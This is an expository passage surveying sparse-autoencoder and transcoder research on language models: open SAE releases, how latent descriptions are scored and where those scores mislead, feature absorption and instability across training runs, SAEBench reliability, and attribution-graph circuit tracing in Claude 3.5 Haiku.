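Gao and colleagues also tested whether single latents could detect 61 known properties of text, such as its sentiment or language. Larger dictionaries generally did better, and the latents outperformed individual coordinates of the residual stream.

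### Open releases

Outside researchers could not repeat this work, because Claude and GPT-4 are proprietary. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, far beyond most academic budgets. Later that year, *Llama Scope*, by He and colleagues, did the same for a model from Meta's Llama family.

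Google DeepMind then covered a newer family of models in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Release | Models | Layers | SAEs | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters | All, but only three in the 27B model | Over 400, or 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity | Separate SAEs for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream |
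| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 256 | The same approach for a Llama model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Ten Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | At least 12 per layer | Chat-model SAEs and transcoders (sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer) for every model size, and tools that span layers |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 544 | Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token |

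*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. People mostly use such models, but many earlier SAEs came from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Which version an SAE is trained on may matter little. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on it directly, judged by how much they raised the model's loss. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base model's SAEs on the chat model's replies.

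Covering every layer lets researchers follow information through a model. *Gemma Scope 2* makes this easier with crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers together, and with cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, according to Google figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made fundamental research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority, but hoped that others would still find them useful.

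The website Neuronpedia lets people explore many of these SAEs without running a model themselves. Visitors to its *gemma-3-27b* page can choose a layer, view a latent's details, or search the descriptions of latents for a topic. The site also offers steering, a circuit tracer, evaluations of SAEs, and downloadable data.

### Automated descriptions

Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers have language models describe them. The usual method, which Cunningham and colleagues used, scores a description by how well a model can predict activations from it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced this method for neurons, calling the prediction step "simulation". They applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest GPT-2, and just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

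Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Detection takes less, since the second model only has to decide which excerpts activate the latent. McDougall and colleagues scored *Gemma Scope 2* by detection. They gave a model the description and a shuffled list of excerpts, only some of which activated the latent. Latents that fired rarely tended to score better.

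### How the scores mislead

A description of a unit can score well while being much too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Describing it as firing on every use of "stop" still gets a high simulation score.

Detection can have the same problem. Suppose a test has ten excerpts on which this unit fires and ten random ones. If none of the random excerpts contains "stop", the broad description classifies all 20 correctly. Replacing the random excerpts with ten that contain "stop" in different phrases, on which the unit doesn't fire, lowers accuracy to 50%, which is chance level. The description has perfect recall because it covers every activation, but poor precision because the unit doesn't fire on most of the text that fits it.

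Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they tried a cheaper method that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. The patterns had a precision of 97% and a recall of 56% for one latent, but only 6% and 5% for another. Token patterns can't express most abstract concepts, so a low score may be due to the method rather than the latent.

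Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the latent. The support is stronger if researchers also include difficult negative examples, like the other uses of "stop", and check that the description doesn't fit other latents equally well. Even an accurate description of what activates a latent may leave out how the latent affects the output, as happened with the "John" neuron. Some newer methods therefore describe a latent's effect on the text the model generates.

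Average scores are also a poor way to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a detection test five times on the same *Gemma Scope* SAE. The score averaged 0.839 and varied little, so a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs would exceed the test's chance variation. But when Chanin trained four slightly different designs, each from three random starting points, scores varied enough between training runs and between stages of training to hide any effect of the design.

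*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raised a more basic problem. In several settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights had average automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on ordinary language models. One likely reason is that an SAE can still find latents that respond to single tokens in a random model, as Bricken and colleagues saw when they shuffled a model's weights.

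## Are the features found the ones the model uses?

An SAE can find readable latents even in a model that has learned nothing, so a readable latent isn't necessarily one of the units the model computes with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal set of units, which they call canonical. It would be unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find the true features.

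### What the reconstruction leaves out

An analysis based on an SAE misses anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. The GPT-4 SAE that Gao and colleagues trained recovered 98.2% of the loss, but using its reconstructions raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Both figures can be right because the first is measured against zero-ablating the residual stream, which severely damages a model, while extra training compute lowers the loss only slowly.

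Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible part of the loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing power used in training. A model trained with a tenth as much computing power then has a reducible loss $10^{0.05}$, or about 1.12, times as high. Making up for that 12% increase would take ten times the computing power, even though it looks small next to the damage from zero ablation.

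The comparison doesn't show what is missing, which could be many rare features or a small part of every common one. It also covers only one layer, and following a computation through several layers with an SAE at each would add errors.

### Latents with gaps

The part of an activation that an SAE does reconstruct can still be misleading. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one latent into several narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Splits like this do little harm because a researcher looking for the letter can easily find both latents, but absorption is harder to notice.

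Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular directions of length one, $s$ and $t$. Since "short" always starts with S, its activation vector is $s + t$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct this vector, and their activations add up to 2. If the "short" latent instead pointed along $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, it could give exactly the same reconstruction by itself, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and the S latent could stay off.

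If 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "short", the average sum of activations for the two solutions is

$$0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 \approx 0.27 .$$

The sparsity penalty therefore favours an S latent that does not fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this solution. When the two features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

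They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 3, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. The researchers used a probe to find the S direction. Latent 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to it as latent 6510's is, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When they asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating latent 1085 did far more damage than ablating any other latent. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was using the information about the letter S, but the SAE had put it in a latent that seemed to be about one word.

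Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption is a particular concern for monitoring, because when a latent for deception does not activate, the model may still be representing deception through a more specific latent.

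### No right size of dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent contains something the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already covers it, the reconstruction gets worse because the same information is added twice. Some latents from the larger SAEs improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

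Making the dictionary larger creates a different problem, because the SAE may learn combinations of features instead of the basic features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. It could also learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The second dictionary is sparser, so training tends to favour it.

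To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE. It split a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These directions were often similar to latents in smaller SAEs. They concluded that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and recommended trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

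This is evidence that latents aren't atomic, but weaker evidence for any particular set of smaller units. A meta-SAE has its own dictionary size and sparsity constraint, so its decomposition of the Einstein latent isn't canonical either. The model may also use the Einstein direction as a whole, even if that direction is close to a sum of others.

### Different runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so an algorithm paired them across two dictionaries to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine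 similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one.)

In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared only 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run.

Some of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a universal list of features.

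The amount of overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, and more after longer training, but less in larger dictionaries. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the latents closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and with 50 million, 29% did. The reconstructions came close to those of the 500-million-token SAE well before the latents did, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have settled. More data is unlikely to remove the differences completely, since Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs still differed after training on 8 billion tokens each.

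However, latents that don't recur seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

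Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable latents weren't just noise. Together they covered much the same subspace in each run, so combinations of them could produce much the same set of directions. Different runs apparently divided this subspace along different axes. But the subspace was large, with an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so its recurrence is little evidence of what any one latent means.

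### Features that need several dimensions

Runs may also choose different axes because some features aren't single directions. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a group of GPT-2 latents together represent the days of the week as a cycle. Such a cycle needs two dimensions. If Monday is day 0, each day $k$ can have the coordinates

$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

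and moving forward by one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. With only the first coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday would both be at 0.62, and nothing would distinguish the day after Monday from the day before it.

An SAE can reconstruct this circle in several ways. Latents can only add positive amounts of their directions, but four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can produce any point on the circle. The pair of axes can be rotated to any angle. Seven latents, one for each day, would also work, with only one needing to be active at a time. Each of these dictionaries is accurate, but if the model calculates with dates by rotating the circle, the circle is a better unit than any single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that runs should be expected to differ when concepts have several dimensions.

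### Random models and random latents

SAE latents from trained and random models often get similar average interpretability scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues suggested that this is because text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network may largely preserve. But they also found a difference that the scores didn't capture when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

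Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They first used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of which were common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well without finding most of the true features.

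They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near their random starting values. One version had a fixed decoder and another a fixed encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and did at least as well on a test of editing facts.

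These results are less damaging than they first appear. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The versions with completely fixed parts also did noticeably worse on some tests, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE and 79% for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

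Trained SAEs can also clearly beat random ones on other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity on matching tasks, including some in formal mathematics. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other.

### Are the benchmarks reliable?

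Korznikov and colleagues took several of their tests from SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' collection of tests, which has become the standard way to compare SAEs. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench measures. For each measure, the table shows the average score of one *Gemma Scope* SAE and the smallest difference between two single scores that would exceed the measure's random variation.

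| Measure | What it tests | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a profession, using 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sae-probes | The same, using 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a model can predict activations from a description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as its language | 0.706 | 0.004 |
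| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating latents for one concept, such as gender, makes a biased classifier of professions less biased | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating latents for one class harms a probe for that class but not probes for others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tracked scores during training. When the tests ablated 500 latents at a time, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommended abandoning both measures. Sae-probes was the most reliable of the six.

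Even the better measures were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. In Chanin's comparison of four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants by more than chance, and four of those seven simply measured reconstruction. For several of the other scores, the best variant was different for each of the three random starting points, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily choose one that scored best by chance.

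On sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues reported 0.69 for a random baseline and 0.72 for a trained SAE. That gap of 0.03 is slightly below the smallest difference that a single run of the test can reliably detect, so the near tie may reflect the test's limited precision as much as the quality of the SAEs.

### What a latent does to the output

Most of these tests start from the text that activates a latent. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead inferred a latent's role from its weights. They compared its encoder direction with the model's token vectors to find the words it responds to, and multiplied its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find the words it promotes.

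By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though the share depends on the thresholds. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the earliest layers promoted coherent words, but over half did in the last layer. Latents that recognised coherent words were more common in the early layers. Latents that do neither may still have a function, such as changing what later attention heads attend to.

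Liu and Deng then ablated some of the latents that promoted a coherent group of words. They compared each with another latent from the same layer that fired at the same position and had a similar size, but promoted no such group. In 88–100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer, ablating the coherent latent changed the logit of its predicted word more than ablating the other latent did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latents. This is good evidence that these latents have the direct effect their weights suggest, though only on the prompts that activated them most strongly.

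A latent may have a different effect on other prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how every logit changed. In three SAE designs for Gemma-2-2B, the changes rarely followed a single consistent direction. Latents tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, but these usually covered several directions. Latents tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects.

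When a latent's effects vary between prompts, a good description of it isn't enough to predict what steering with it will do. A copying latent with varied effects could still be a real unit, because if it helps to copy "Mary" in one prompt and "apple" in another, its effect on the logits should differ between them.

### Why studies disagree

In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating four separate claims as one. The claims are that an SAE recovers a known set of features, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that an explanation based on the latents is faithful to the model's computation, and that the latents are useful for some task. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, a latent can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works is wrong.

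Studies of the same claim can also disagree because they use different baselines. Some found that classifiers built on SAE latents did better than ordinary classifiers built on the model's last-token activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifiers combine activations from the whole text, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole disagreement to the baselines, because the studies also differed in other ways, such as their models and data.

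The rest of the procedure matters too. In one test of controlling which language a model writes in, steering with a direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a similar method that used SAE latents. But the two methods worked best at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. The same latent can also help with one goal and hinder another. Information about language helps to control a model's output, but it hinders a search engine that should match texts by meaning in any language.

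### Hypotheses that survive causal tests

SAEs can be useful without finding canonical units, because a researcher can treat a latent as a hypothesis about the model and test it by intervening. When Templeton and colleagues ablated the California latent, Claude 3 Sonnet became less likely to answer "Sacramento", and that result stands even if another SAE would have divided the same information differently. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption in a similar way, using an imperfect dictionary to find where the model stored the first letter of "short" and confirming it by ablation.

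How much such a test proves depends on its controls. Besides leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size and using replacement values that occur naturally. They also warn that a successful edit may change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed for activation patching.

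For example, suppose that one coordinate of an activation is 1 for prompts about California and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the model reads it. A second coordinate strongly affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher tests the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which does distinguish the prompts, by patching it from a California prompt, with activation $(1, 0)$, into another prompt, with activation $(0, 0)$. The patched activation is

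$$(0,0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot v\big]\, v = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

The second coordinate is now ½, so the output changes, although the model never uses this direction to represent California. Conversely, ablating a latent that the model does use may have little effect if another component takes over, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit.

Testing a whole circuit is harder, because researchers have to show that each latent affects the next in the way they propose. An incomplete dictionary can also leave out some of the steps. To account for this, Marks and colleagues included the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate component in their sparse feature circuits. If much of an effect passes through the error, the latents explain only part of the computation.

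## How is a model's computation traced from prompt to answer?

Templeton and colleagues ablated the California latent and showed that it mattered to Claude 3 Sonnet's answer, but not what had activated the latent or which later parts of the model used it. Tracing these connections with an SAE is hard because an SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, not how an MLP layer transforms them.

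Suppose two latents with activations $f_1$ and $f_2$ feed an MLP neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$. Raising $f_1$ from 0 to 1 increases the neuron's activation by 1 if $f_2$ is 1, but has no effect if $f_2$ is 0, so no single number describes how much the first latent contributes. In a real model, a latent typically involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the problem much worse. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued that circuits built from SAE latents therefore tend to be either too large to study or unclear about which connections hold only for one input.

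### Transcoders

Their solution, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), was to use a transcoder, which has the same parts as an SAE but a different training target. An SAE rebuilds its own input. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

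Its latents can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. An active latent $s$ adds $f_s d_s$ to the residual stream, where $d_s$ is its decoder direction. A latent $t$ in a later layer reads the stream along its encoder direction $e_t$, so the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

$$f_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The activation $f_s$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

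Moving from SAEs to transcoders also introduced a new risk. A transcoder is supposed to describe a computation, but it can produce the right output by a different method from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admitted to having underappreciated this risk at the time. An SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, so it is valid if it reconstructs the activation accurately from readable latents.

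### Latents that write to many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents' activations and the predicted MLP output are

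$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training compares $\hat{y}^\ell$ with the true output $y^\ell$ at every layer and adds a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\; a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

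Here $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active latent adds only slightly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active latents.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. The table describes the largest transcoder for each model.

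| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Active latents per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Letting each latent write to many layers makes circuits shorter. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition appears as another step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row with per-layer transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder, latents in layer 1 replaced that chain.

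The drawback of a cross-layer transcoder is its size. For an 18-layer model, it has roughly nine times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 data-centre chip.

### Replacing the model

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer's output replaced by the transcoder's, while the attention layers run as usual. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

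Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then make two changes to the replacement:

- They add an error term, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, at every layer and token position, which corrects whatever the transcoder got wrong.
- They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators in the normalisation steps, which means holding them at the values they had in the original model.

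The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But the match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is close to the curve there but may diverge from it further away.

### The edges of the graph

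Freezing these parts leaves the latents' own thresholds as the only nonlinearity. The input to any latent is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts, which an attribution graph displays. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J^{\ell}\, e_t,$$

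where the sum runs over the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads the stream. The matrix $J^\ell$ adds up every route from there to $t$, whether it stays in the residual stream or passes through attention heads. Since the attention patterns are frozen, $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed number for the prompt. The edges entering a latent add up to its input before the threshold.

A small graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" might look like this, with invented numbers:

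| From | To | Source activation | Fixed weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" latent | "Texas" latent | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Error | "Texas" latent | | | 1 |
| "Texas" latent | "Say Austin" latent | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Capital" latent | "Say Austin" latent | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error | "Say Austin" latent | | | 1 |
| "Say Austin" latent | Logit of "Austin" | 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| "Texas" latent | Logit of "Austin" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
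| Error | Logit of "Austin" | | | 2 |

The "Texas" latent receives 3 + 1 = 4, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 4. The "say Austin" latent receives 5, and the logit is 10.

To measure a node's overall importance, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and divide each one by the total entering its target. The strength of a path is the product of these shares. If the matrix $N$ holds the shares, the total over paths of every length is

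$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

In the example, "Texas" supplies 0.2 of the logit directly. It also supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 0.6 of the logit, so its total influence is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44. "Dallas" supplies three-quarters of the input to "Texas", so its influence is 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.33, and "capital" has an influence of 0.24. The remaining 0.43 comes from errors. If the "Dallas" and "capital" latents get all their input from the prompt's tokens, 57% of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt, a percentage called the replacement score.

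### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. It also removes real parts of the computation. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the default graph of 55 nodes. (Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors, so it gives partial credit where the replacement score doesn't.)

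The remaining latents often have overlapping roles. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three of the active latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. The researchers therefore combined the three into a "supernode". The simplified graph has a path from each of the last three words to latents for that word's first letter, and from there to latents that promote "DAG".

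People have to choose these groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the latents automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Researchers have since automated some of the search through graphs, for example by clustering nodes at several levels of detail, but circuits with several hundred nodes remain hard to interpret.

Grouping also makes prompts hard to compare. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. Each latent seemed to cover only some of the contexts in which the model outputs the word.

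### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to check its predictions by changing the original model. In the Austin example, setting the "Dallas" latent to zero cuts the input to "Texas" from 4 to 1. If the threshold of "Texas" is 1.5, it switches off. "Say Austin" then falls to 3, and the logit falls to 3 × 1.2 + 2 = 5.6.

In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for each word. This weakened the latents for that word's first letter, as the graph predicted, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the latents for saying "DA". Some tests needed larger changes. For example, a group with only one latent, for saying "A" in the right position, had little effect on the answer until they multiplied its activation by −5. They suspected this was because their latents capture each mechanism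 only partly.

If the attention patterns are frozen, changing one latent almost has to change the next by the amount on the edge, because the edge is calculated from the same weights. Correctly predicting that change is therefore little evidence, and the real test is whether the effects continue as predicted through later steps. The researchers also usually tried the intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which made the tests easier to pass.

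As a broader check, they ablated every latent in the graph across 20 prompts and compared the resulting changes in later latents with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others.

Predicting the size of the effects was harder. The same change in the original model and in the local replacement model had effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the differences grew quickly over further layers, and the predicted sizes could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting direction and considerably worse at predicting size. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence for individual steps than for exactly how a long chain of steps produces the answer.

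### Errors and silent latents

An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The replacement score on this prompt was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones, so 39% of the influence came from errors even with the cross-layer transcoder. In a harder case, someone used scrambled spelling and capitalization to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware. The model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the scrambled words because almost all the nodes on those words were errors.

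The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. The researchers found these latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on latents active on at least one of the two. This works if researchers already suspect what the model might otherwise have done.

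### Why the model looked there

Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to one word instead of another. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows what the heads copied but not why they attended to it. Similarly, when the model chooses option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph mostly shows it copying the letter B. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that this problem made many of their graphs "essentially useless".

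Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, offered a partial solution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query from one position and a key from another. Both come from the residual stream, which an SAE can write as a sum of latents. Apart from some extra terms for biases and errors, the score is then a sum over pairs:

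$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{s}\sum_{t} f_s^{(i)} f_t^{(j)}\; d_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_t$$

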